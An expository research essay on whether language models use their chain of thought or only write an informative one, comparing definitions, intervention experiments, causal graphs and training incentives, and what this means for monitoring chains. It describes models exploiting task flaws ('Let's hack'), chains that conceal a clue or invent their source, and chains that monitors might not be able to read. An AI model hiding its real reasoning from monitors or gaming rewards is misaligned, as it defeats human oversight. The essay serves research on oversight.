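# Does a language model use its chain of thought, or only write an informative one?

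## Using a chain of thought and writing an informative one

A chain of thought (a chain, for short) is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Given a word problem, a model may list the quantities and work out a subtotal before stating the result. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this to using scratch paper so that nobody has to hold the numbers in their head. Nye and colleagues described a "Scratchpad" for language models in 2021, and a year later Wei and colleagues introduced the name "Chain-of-Thought", which is still used. At first people got chains by asking for them in the prompt. Developers have since built reasoning models, which learn during training to write at length before they answer.

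A chain of thought may be the reasoning that produced the model's answer, as most readers assume. But a model can also write good reasoning, from which anyone could get the answer, while reaching its own answer some other way. The text can look identical in both cases.

### How a model writes a chain and then an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, passes it through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The procedure is the same for the chain of thought and the answer.

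In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why writing things down helps a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. Within one run of the network, information passes from lower layers to higher ones. A result that forms in the higher layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token, which the next run then reads. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one run must therefore go through the text at some point.

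Shorter calculations need not pass through the chain. The question stays in view while the model writes its answer, and Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* that a model that can see the full context may ignore the chain or rely on it only partly. A direct path is any route by which the question determines the answer without passing through the content of the chain. The model might work out the answer while reading the question, before it writes anything. It might also work out the answer while writing the chain, because each token brings another pass through the layers, and those passes can continue a computation that the text never mentions. Viteri and colleagues train models to answer with the question removed, but in ordinary use a direct path is always available, and only a test can show how much a model relies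 on it.

### Load-bearing and informative

A chain of thought is load-bearing when its content causes the model's answer, so that changing the content changes the answer to match. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) gives a model a list of invented facts of the form "the r of X is Y" and has it follow several links in a row, naming each stop on the way. Suppose the model writes "Step 2: Grunkum". If that step is load-bearing, replacing Grunkum with a different name should lead to the answer that the new name implies under the listed facts. A change to some other answer is weaker evidence, because the substitution may just have disrupted the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only switches to the predicted answer.

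Other researchers use "load-bearing" more loosely. Viteri and colleagues concluded that standard chains are not load-bearing from earlier experiments in which altering the text of a chain often left the answer unchanged. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call a chain load-bearing if the answer becomes much less probable without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use the term for how tightly the tokens of a chain constrain what comes next, which they measure by putting an error into one step. A single chain could pass one of these tests and fail another, so percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

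A chain of thought is informative if a reader can recover the answer from it, whether or not the model used it to reach that answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) expresses both properties in terms of probability, using *q* for the question, *t* for the chain and *y* for the answer. If the model ignores its chain, then *y* is independent of *t* given *q*, so someone who knows the question learns nothing more about the model's answer from the chain. If the chain is complete for a reader, then *y* is independent of *q* given *t*, so someone who has read the chain learns nothing more about the answer from the question. Neither independence condition implies the other.

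### The four combinations

Researchers have described or deliberately built a case of each combination.

- Used and informative: on a geometry task, a model that Yu and colleagues trained writes out slopes and line equations and computes where the lines meet. Its answer depends on those lines, and an outside checker can reproduce it from them.
- Used but unreadable: Liu and colleagues trained a model on chains in which a fixed codebook had replaced the numerals and the vocabulary of the task. The model needs the text, and a reader without the codebook cannot follow it.
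- Informative but unused: the model in the lookup task writes "Step 2: Grunkum", which is right, and then gets its answer through an internal route that never consults the step.
- Neither: on a matrix-manipulation task of Yu and colleagues, the chain shrinks to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the instructions, while the model improves its accuracy by learning shortcuts.

A chain of thought can be unreadable without containing a secret code. Yu and colleagues note that an answer might depend strongly on reasoning that is vague or leaves out key steps. A model can also use only part of a chain. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, become strongly confident of their final answer and then keep writing without revealing it, mostly on easy recall questions. The start of such a chain may have contributed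 to the answer, and the rest very little.

A model can also need a chain without needing its content. Liu and colleagues built an example by training a model on mismatched text, so that it answers a question about alternating binary strings after a passage of calendar arithmetic. The passage is irrelevant to the question, but each of its tokens gives the network another run, and the model may use those runs to calculate. If an experimenter deletes a chain and accuracy falls, the cause could therefore be the missing content or the missing runs. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues also test the model with the chain replaced by an irrelevant one of the same number of tokens. If this swap doesn't harm the answer, the original chain is not load-bearing under the definition above, even if the model needs to write something.

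Their example of an unused chain is less convincing. They put the correct answer in the prompt, train the model to write out the full reasoning anyway, and conclude that the reasoning cannot have contributed to the answer. That is reasonable to presume, but the model could still copy the answer from the end of its chain instead of from the prompt.

### Informative about what

"Recover the answer" can mean recovering the model's own answer or the correct one. Asked for 48 + 75, a model might forget to carry the one, write a chain that ends in 113, and answer 113. The chain is then a good guide to the model's answer but a poor one to the correct answer. If the chain had ended in 123 and the model had still answered 113, the chain would have pointed to the correct answer instead of the model's. Viteri and colleagues call a chain informative to the extent that it makes the correct answer more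 probable. Boppana and colleagues use a monitor, a second model that reads the chain to predict the answer the first model will give.

A chain may also be informative about what caused the answer, which can differ from whether the model uses the chain and whether the chain is informative about the answer itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that explains its predictions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighting shows whether to trust the prediction, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly advise against using correct-answer labels to judge whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, because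 an explanation should serve for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a model a mathematics problem too hard for it, along with a clue that revealed the answer. A second model then read the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and judged whether the first model had solved the problem or used a clue. Its judgement was almost always correct, even when the chain did not acknowledge the clue. METR had to prompt the models rather unnaturally to get them to use the clues reliably, and it concedes that this may have made them mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

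### Load-bearing and faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful interpretability" to work by Harrington and colleagues in 1985. Their contribution was to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. This may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on the explanation. In August 2022 Lanham published a post on overseeing language models through the reasoning they write out, and a year later Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested chains for faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

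A chain of thought is load-bearing if the answer depends on it, but to be faithful it must also accurately describe how the model reached the answer. Jia and Mu distinguish the link from the model's internal computation to the chain from the link between the chain and the answer, and claim to measure only the second. A toy example from METR shows how a load-bearing chain can be unfaithful. The model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, which is 16, then adds 7 and answers 23. If someone changed the 16 to 18 and the model then answered 25, the chain would be load-bearing, but it would still give a false account of where the numbers came from, since they came from the clue. In another of METR's examples, the model writes no arithmetic and attributes the number 23 to divine inspiration. The model could still take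 its final answer from that line.

Researchers disagree about how much a chain may leave out and still count as faithful. The dream chain fails METR's strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, but passes its relaxed standard, which requires only that the chain show every major step of the reasoning. The relaxed standard seems generous here, since the chain invents its source. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, because this assumes that a network's computation can be read out neatly as a step-by-step narrative. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, people leave things out of their explanations too. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued earlier that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They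 proposed that researchers speak of degrees of faithfulness.

Evidence that a chain of thought is unfaithful is not always evidence that the model didn't use it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions and found that these changed models' answers, though the chains did not mention them. The bias may have affected the answer without going through the chain. It may equally have biased the reasoning the model wrote, which then led to the answer. In that case the chain was unfaithful because it left out the bias, but the model still used it.

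### Answer-only rewards, interventions and forced answers

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. An answer-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and training with one is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This reward doesn't require the answer to come from the chain of thought, and Liu and colleagues attribute chains written after the model has settled on an answer to this missing requirement.

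Researchers use interventions to find out whether an answer came from the chain. They change something and see what happens to the answer. Jia and Mu alter one step of the text, cut everything after it and make the model continue from there. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane leave the text unchanged and replace the network's internal state at the tokens where the model names a step. In forced answering, a simpler intervention, the experimenter cuts the chain at some point and makes the model answer immediately. If the model's confidence in its answer is already as high after a tenth of the chain as at the end, the rest probably contributed little.

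### Why it matters for oversight

Korbak and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argue that developers should use chains of thought to supervise their models. An automated monitor would read each chain and flag suspicious passages, such as "Let's hack", which models have written while exploiting flaws in their tasks. The developer could then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely.

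Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that monitoring a model's chain of thought will work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to think out loud because it cannot do the whole calculation inside the network. On easier tasks, it may think out loud anyway out of habit, which they consider the less robust reason. When a model needs its chain of thought, some of its reasoning must pass through the text, but people may not be able to read it. For readability, Korbak and colleagues rely on the model's habit, learned from human writing, of using words in their ordinary meanings. Even a chain that is necessary and readable might leave out the harmful part of the reasoning, and some harmful acts may take too little thought to need a chain.

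Jia and Mu go further and claim that monitoring is meaningful only if the chain causally constrains the answer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because METR's reader could detect the use of clues so simple that the model didn't need a chain to understand them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* treats monitorability as an alternative to faithfulness and uses a language model to score chains for legibility and coverage. But these scores come from reading the text, so a chain that the model never uses could still score well.

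A chain of thought has some protection against becoming less informative if the model needs it to do the task. The model would get worse at the task if it stopped writing the relevant content, and its developers would see the drop. If the model writes an informative chain but doesn't need it, further training could make the chain vague or misleading without lowering accuracy.

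## Why answer accuracy cannot tell the two apart

Developers mostly judge a reasoning model by its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. High accuracy doesn't show that the model used its chain of thought to reach its answers.

A model could write many different chains for the same question. Its chance of giving a particular answer is an average over all of them, in which each chain counts according to how likely the model is to write it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) expresses this as a sum. With *q*, *t* and *y* again standing for the question, the chain and the answer, it is:

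p(*y* | *q*) = Σₜ p(*t* | *q*) × p(*y* | *q*, *t*)

Here p(*t* | *q*) is the probability that the model writes chain *t* for question *q*, and p(*y* | *q*, *t*) is the probability that it then answers *y*. If *y* is the correct answer, the left-hand side is the model's accuracy on *q*.

Two models can have the same accuracy even if only one of them uses its chain of thought. Suppose a model writes correct working 80% of the time and always answers with whatever its working gives. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Another model also writes correct working 80% of the time, but has an 80% chance of answering correctly whatever it has written. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. An answer-only reward therefore gives both models the same reward on average.

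Someone who read the transcripts could tell these two models apart, because the second would write incorrect reasoning followed by a correct answer in 16% of its attempts, and the first never would. This check works only because the second model's answer sometimes doesn't match its chain of thought.

### Two models with identical transcripts

Suppose two models take a test of 100 sums such as 17 + 25 + 38. Model A does the addition as it writes "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80" and copies the last number as its answer. Model B works out 80 while reading the question, then writes the same steps to match. Suppose also that both models make the same mistakes on the same 20 sums, and that B's written steps always lead to the total it has already computed, even when that total is wrong. Both models then score 80 out of 100, and their transcripts are identical.

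Testing the models on more sums of the same kind would not help. For each sum, both models always write the same chain, so p(*t* | *q*) is zero for every other chain. The formula therefore gives zero weight to what a model would answer after any other chain, and A and B differ only in those answers. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that two mechanisms produce the same observations, so no number of those observations can show which mechanism produced them.

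To separate the models, an experimenter has to either give them a chain that neither would write or look inside the networks. If the experimenter changes 42 to 52 in the chain and lets each model continue, A adds 38 to 52 and answers 90, while B still answers 80. Inside the networks, A and B do different things even when the chain is unedited.

Yu and colleagues' condition for an unused chain is that *y* is independent of *t* given *q*. In the example, this condition separates A from B only if the experimenter sets *t*. Otherwise, A's chain never varies once the question is fixed, so A's answer can't vary with it, and the condition holds for A as well as B. Yu and colleagues do set *t*, by cutting chains short.

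Unlike A and B, real models usually pick tokens partly at random, so one of them will occasionally write 52 on its own. If it then answers 80, the wrong line did not determine the answer. If it answers 90, we can't tell whether the line did, because a single error inside the network could have produced both the 52 and the 90. Transcripts can therefore reveal some chains that didn't determine the answer, but agreement between a chain and an answer never proves that the model used the chain.

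An edit can separate A from B only if it is something neither model would write, so it is always unnatural. Jia and Mu concede that no model would write the errors they insert on its own, but they argue that models in use increasingly receive text they didn't write, such as tool output, retrieved documents or another model's reasoning. Edits are therefore a fair test of how a model handles planted errors. Drawing conclusions about the model's own chains also requires assuming that the inserted error doesn't change how the model works. A model that normally copies from its chain might redo the sum because 52 contradicts the question, and then it would answer 80, as B does.

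### The causal graphs

A causal graph shows which things influence which, with an arrow for each direct influence. For a question, a chain and an answer, three graphs matter most:

| Graph | How the model reaches its answer | Answer after 42 becomes 52 |
|---|---|---|
| question → chain → answer | The chain is a mediator: the question affects the answer only through it | 90 |
| chain ← question → answer | The question is a common cause of the chain and the answer, which don't affect each other | 80 |
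| question → chain → answer, plus question → answer | The model draws on both | 90, 80 or something else |

All three can produce chains that agree with the answers, and the design of a transformer permits any of them.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which graph fits a given model on a given task. They replaced the model's chain with a corrupted one, or with a perfect one where they had it, and checked whether accuracy changed. Separately, they kept the chain fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a remark that a wrong answer was probably correct. They drew an arrow in the graph wherever the change in accuracy was statistically significant.

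GPT-3.5's results clearly matched the common-cause graph on long additions and the graph with the chain as a mediator on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On the additions, it scored 78.2% with its own chains, 76.8% with perfect ones and 76.4% with ones whose digits were scrambled, so the content of the chain made no significant difference. Adding the misleading remark, with the chain unchanged, cut its accuracy to 22.8%. On GSM8K, perfect chains raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 100% and scrambled ones lowered it to 1.8%, while the misleading remark had almost no effect.

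Across 24 combinations of model and task, Bao and colleagues found the pure mediator graph four times, the common cause five times and the mixed graph ten times. In the other five, neither kind of change had a significant effect, which they call isolation. More accurate models did not reliably have better graphs. GPT-4's average accuracy was 41% higher than GPT-3.5's in relative terms, but each model fitted the mediator graph on only two of the six tasks.

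A follow-up matches the worked example even more closely. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same kind of nine-digit additions. GPT-4 got 99.8% right and R1 got 99.6%. When the working was randomised, GPT-4 still scored 99.4%, but R1 fell to 27.8%. Two models with nearly the same accuracy responded very differently to an edited chain.

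R1 writes a long passage of thinking and then a shorter worked solution, and this effect came from the solution. When Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking and kept the solution, accuracy stayed at 99.4%. R1 may have taken its answer from the nearest lines. The thinking could still have mattered earlier by shaping the solution, but this test cannot detect that because it holds the solution fixed.

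These graphs start from the instruction, not the question, because Bao and colleagues keep the question fixed and vary the instruction around it. A missing arrow from instruction to answer means that rewording the instruction or adding a misleading remark made no significant difference. The model may still have worked out the answer directly from the question. Model B ignores its chain, but it would look like a common-cause case if misleading remarks swayed it and an isolated case if they didn't.

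The labels also depend on statistical significance, and therefore on the number of questions. Fu and colleagues drew an arrow for a relative effect of 1.8% on 500 addition problems, but not for one of 7.1% on a logic test with 204 questions. GPT-4 on GSM8K fitted the mediator graph in the 2024 paper but was classified as isolated in the 2025 paper. The measured effects are more informative than the labels, and a label for one task shouldn't be taken as a fact about the model in general.

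Fu and colleagues found the mediator graph more often in models trained with RLVR, but Yu and colleagues found that RLVR often made the answer depend less on the chain. The reward alone does not determine whether a model will learn to use its chain of thought.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break the requirements for a faithful chain into three properties.

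- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer. Formally, H(*y* | *t*) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the chain is known.
- **Completeness:** the chain contains everything in the question that bears on the answer. Formally, I(*q*; *y* | *t*) is close to zero, where I is conditional mutual information, the amount that the question adds for someone who already has the chain.
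- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the chain, so that disturbing the chain changes the answer.

Sufficiency and completeness concern what the text contains, while necessity concerns how the model uses it. Jia and colleagues stress that nobody can determine necessity by reading transcripts. Necessity is close to what "load-bearing" means here, but editing a load-bearing chain must also change the answer in the way the edit implies.

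Jia and colleagues describe the properties as logically independent. Four chains for the sum 17 + 25 + 38 show how they come apart:

| What the model does | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on 80, then writes full working to match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes only "17 + 25 = 42", then takes 38 from the question and adds it | No | No | Yes |
| Writes "this is a hard one" and picks a number at random | No | Yes | No |
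| Writes working that ends in 80, then answers 85 because of a hint in the question | Yes, to an outside reader | No | No |

The random guess counts as complete only in a degenerate sense. The question adds nothing to the chain because nothing could predict the answer.

If both properties describe the same probabilities, perfect sufficiency implies completeness. The information that the question adds cannot exceed the uncertainty left after reading the chain, so when that uncertainty is zero, the question adds nothing. Sufficiency need not imply completeness when a different model judges sufficiency, as in Jia and colleagues' work. In the case with the hint, the second model reads the chain and is confident that the answer is 80, but the first model's answer depends on whether the question contained a hint, which the chain doesn't mention.

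Jia and colleagues argue that a faithful chain must have all three properties, but these may not be enough under a strict standard of faithfulness. For example, METR's chain about the dream could pass all these tests even though the source it gives for the numbers is invented.

### Used but not needed

Suppose model A could also do the sum without its chain. If we delete the chain and make A answer immediately, it still answers 80. If we keep the chain but change 42 to 52 in it, A answers 90, so A uses its chain even though it doesn't need it.

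Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. In A's case the second cause is on standby, like a backup generator. If the lights stay on after someone cuts the mains, the mains could still have been powering them before.

Removing a model's chain of thought tests whether the model needs it, while testing whether the model uses it requires leaving a chain in place and changing its contents. Jia and Mu draw this distinction between their method and the earlier one of Lanham and colleagues, who removed steps and made models answer early.

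Confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions. Yu and colleagues' score for Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) compares the final answer's probability after each shortened version of the chain with its probability after the whole chain. They take a score of zero to mean that the answer depends only on the question. But a model like A, which has also computed the sum internally as a backup, would score close to zero even though it copies its answer from the chain. A low score shows that the model could have answered without the rest of the chain at that point. To show that it actually did so, someone would have to alter the chain's content.

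To support their interpretation, Yu and colleagues trained a control version of the model to answer without any chain. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with low scores, the control did about as well or better. This is good evidence that those tasks don't require a chain, but because the control was trained differently, it can't show how the original model reached its answers.

Changing the content can also miss cases where the model uses its chain of thought. A model might read 52, write "wait, that should be 42" and still answer 80, though the correction shows that it read the line. Jia and Mu therefore count explicit corrections separately from cases where the model continues as if the error weren't there. A switch from 80 to 90 is strong evidence of use, but an unchanged 80 is weaker evidence against it, particularly for models that have learned to check their work.

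### How training reinforces useless text

Training on correct answers might still indirectly favour chains of thought that the model uses, if it tended to remove text that had no effect on the answer. The usual training method gives little reason to expect this.

Reinforcement learning for language models generally uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the network to make successful attempts more probable. In a basic version, each attempt changes the network in proportion to:

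(*r* − *b*) × Σₖ ∇ log p(token *k* | everything before it)

Here *r* is the attempt's reward and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same question. The symbol ∇ is the direction to adjust the network to make a token more probable. The sum covers every token the model wrote, and (*r* − *b*) is the same for all of them, so an essential subtraction and a pointless aside get the same multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this problem of credit assignment, where one reward has to supervise many tokens, as the main problem with training on a final reward.

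Training reinforces text that appears in a larger share of right attempts than of wrong ones, whether or not the text helped to produce the answers. If a model gets six out of ten attempts at a sum right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the baseline is 0.6. Right attempts then get a multiplier of +0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. A phrase that appears in three right attempts and two wrong ones gets 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, so the effects cancel out. A phrase that appears in five right attempts and one wrong one gets 5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = +1.4, so the model will use it more. The actual change also depends on how probable the phrase already was.

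Text in a chain of thought can correlate with correct answers without helping to produce them. A model might write "carry the one" mainly when its internal calculation has registered the carry. The phrase then predicts a correct answer, so training that rewards correct answers makes it more frequent, even if the model takes its answer from the internal calculation. With a limited number of attempts, some phrases will also become more frequent because they appeared alongside correct answers by chance.

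A model can also keep writing out its working after it stops needing it. Early in training it might need to write out its sums, as A does. After enough practice it may learn to do them internally and turn into B. Its accuracy doesn't fall, its transcripts needn't change, and the reward no longer depends on whether it reads the working or ignores it. The working stays because nothing penalises it. Researchers have called this vestigial reasoning, after organs that lost their function during evolution. A length penalty would push the model to drop the working, but then the reward would no longer depend on the answer alone.

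*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) suggests that answer-only rewards also explain a related mismatch, between a model's reasoning and the answer it shows to the user. Twelve models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases, and in 55.4% of these the reasoning contained words related to the hint while the visible answer did not. An answer-only reward gives a model no incentive to make its reasoning and visible answer agree, but a widespread mismatch among models trained this way is only weak evidence that the reward caused it.

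*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can write useless steps and still earn almost the maximum reward. In the paper's puzzle, the model gets a jumbled list of links that form two separate trails of points. It is given a starting point on one trail and has to name the point at the end. The efficient method is to walk forward, writing down one point at a time. But a model can also step backward most of the time, forward occasionally and almost never across to the other trail. This model eventually reaches the right end and earns almost the maximum reward, however long its designer makes it wander.

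Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training need not settle on such a solution. With enough easy examples, in which the starting point is near the end, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to go straight to the end. Learning can therefore favour efficiency even when the reward permits detours, which counts against the idea that training will always leave chains full of unnecessary steps. The result is less reassuring about models like B, because the puzzle was chosen so that no model of fixed depth could reliably solve it without writing out intermediate steps.

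### When accuracy does imply use

Answer accuracy can show that a model uses its chain of thought if the model cannot solve the task without writing down intermediate results. When it solves such a task, it must be using what it writes.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that their puzzle is such a task. If a transformer with any fixed number of layers must answer immediately, then for some trail length and some mix of starting points, its success rate stays below 100% by a fixed margin, whatever its weights. The same holds if it may first write a fixed number of tokens. Roughly, a long enough trail takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow. The proof assumes that the network stores its weights with limited precision, and it relies on a conjecture about circuits that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

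When the model can write down each point, a single layer is enough to bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. In the efficient solution, the network reads the last point it wrote, finds the link that leads on from it and writes the next point. If an experimenter replaced that point with one from the other trail, the model would follow that trail and end up at the wrong end. The model therefore depends on its chain of thought, and in this case, unlike most, accuracy alone is enough to imply it.

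Even here, accuracy doesn't show that every step matters. The wandering model also has to write its steps down, because each one starts from where the last one ended, but most of them contribute nothing to the final answer. Accuracy doesn't guarantee that people can read the steps, either.

The extra runs of the network that come with writing might also help, whatever the text contains. Bao and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved algorithmic tasks with meaningless filler tokens in place of reasoning. Filler such as a fixed row of dots gives the network more places to calculate in parallel, but it can't record intermediate results. It could therefore help with a task that splits into many small parts, but it shouldn't be enough for a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

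Most practical tasks come with no such proof, so researchers compare accuracy with and without a chain. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Asking for a chain raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with a chain and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. The results suggest that outside mathematics and logic, a right answer is usually poor evidence that the model used its chain, because the model would probably have been right without it. These comparisons cover chains requested in a prompt, and models trained heavily in reasoning may differ.

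Sprague and colleagues also point out that a fair comparison should give both methods the same amount of computation, since writing a chain takes more than answering directly. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right with its own chains and at most 30 without them. Writing a chain, through either its content or the extra computation, must then have made the difference on at least 60 questions. If irrelevant text of the same length raises the score from 30 to 45, the extra computation could account for 15 of those questions, which leaves at least 45 for the chain's content. But irrelevant text may also distract the model and hide some of the benefit of extra computation, so the figure of 45 is reliable only if the experimenter has tried hard to find irrelevant text that raises the score.

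## What an outside reader can recover from the chain

Accuracy measures only the final answer, so many researchers test the chain of thought itself by giving it to another reader, sometimes a person but more often a second language model, which can read thousands of chains. Some researchers ask the reader for the answer, while others ask what led the first model to its answer.

### Sufficiency of Reasoning

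Yu and colleagues designed a three-step score called Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) to test whether a chain is complete for a reader.

1. A program deletes the model's final answer from the chain wherever it appears in exactly the same form.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads what is left and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it.
3. If the two predictions match, the chain scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

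Yu and colleagues compare only the two answers the verifier outputs. Comparing the probabilities it gives to every possible answer would be ideal, but companies that sell access to strong models generally don't reveal those in full. They used GPT-4o mini as the verifier and found that switching to another strong model made almost no difference.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum 17 + 25 + 38 and writes the chain "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80". Deleting the answer leaves "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 =", from which the verifier can get 80 with or without the question, so the chain scores 1. If the chain had been "I'll add these in order", the verifier would get 80 only if it also had the question, so the chain would score 0.

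Yu and colleagues call SR "permissive" because a chain can score well without containing every necessary step. They are more confident that a low score means a chain is vague. In their data, chains that scored well on SR and their causal score, CIR, also tended to contain more concrete steps and calculations.

The scoring rule has other gaps. The last step compares the verifier's two predictions with each other, not with the model's own answer. If the model writes working that leads to 80 and then answers 85, the verifier can predict 80 both times, and the chain scores 1. A chain that only repeats the question can also score 1, because a capable verifier can solve the problem from the copy. The program also deletes only exact matches, so it would leave the word "eighty" in the chain.

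A low score can also be misleading. Suppose the model misreads 25 as 52 and writes clear working for 17 + 52 + 38, which comes to 107. The verifier predicts 107 from the chain alone, but if it also sees the question, it may notice the misreading and predict 80. The chain then scores 0, even though it shows where the model went wrong.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Yu and colleagues delete the answer to prevent leakage, where a text helps the reader only because it states the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already addressed this problem for short explanations that accompany a model's answers. They wanted to measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. An explanation may seem to help when the observer could have guessed the output from the question alone, or it may help only by repeating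 the output. For example, one of their models, asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, chose "exhaustion" and explained that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted.

In their method, the observer is another model, which predicts the first model's output from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. An explanation leaks if the observer gets the output right from the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is 1 if the observer is right with both but wrong with only the question, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. The score, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight:

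LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and the observer is right 60% of the time from the question alone in both groups. Adding the explanation raises this to 100% for the leaking group and lowers it to 50% for the other. The overall gain is 35 percentage points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points.

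Such a lopsided split is realistic. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one standard dataset and 97% in another. They want to know whether an explanation conveys anything else, and don't consider leaking a fault in itself. But when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score, so a few unusual examples could change it a lot.

LAS is also poorly suited to chains of thought. If a chain contains complete working, a reader can get the answer from it without seeing the question, so LAS groups it with a chain that contains only "the answer is 80". The non-leaking group would consist largely of incomplete or misleading chains. SR handles this better because the working can still score highly after the answer is removed.

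Hase and colleagues also compared models that wrote an explanation from the question alone with models that wrote one to fit a particular answer. The second group got higher LAS scores. One design in that group scored close to human explanations, and in another the model explained an answer it had already chosen. These models were small by today's standards, but the result shows that text a model writes to justify an answer can be more useful to a reader than text it writes beforehand, so a helpful explanation is not necessarily one the model used.

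### Giving part of a chain to a weaker model

A reader can also continue a partial chain. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that a model will reach the correct answer by continuing it. They estimate this by having the model continue the chain 128 times and calculating the share of answers that are correct.

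The researchers then gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's chain, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With as little as 20% of the chain, the weaker models began to solve problems they had failed before. The small model Qwen3-0.6B improved when it continued chains from Qwen3-32B, which is about fifty times its size. It also improved with chains from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another company, though chains seemed to transfer better between models of the same family.

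Bachmann and colleagues explain this by the way difficulty is distributed in a solution. Often one or two steps are hard and the rest is routine. Anyone who has to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 without a calculator has a lot of multiplying to do, unless they know that

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

With n = 28, the square root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. A partial chain that contains the identity already includes the hard part of the solution.

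The weaker models' improvement is good evidence that the stronger models' chains contain useful mathematics in a form that other models can follow. Filler, or a code that only the model that wrote it could use, should not have helped them. However, a fifth of a very long chain may already contain the answer or a guess at it, which would again be leakage.

The experiment also shows why text may be useful without having produced the answer. For the Qwen2.5 models, Bachmann and colleagues used the tidy solution that the strong model, Qwen3-235B, writes after it finishes thinking, not the thinking itself. The strong model has usually settled on an answer by then, yet the opening of the solution still helped the weaker models.

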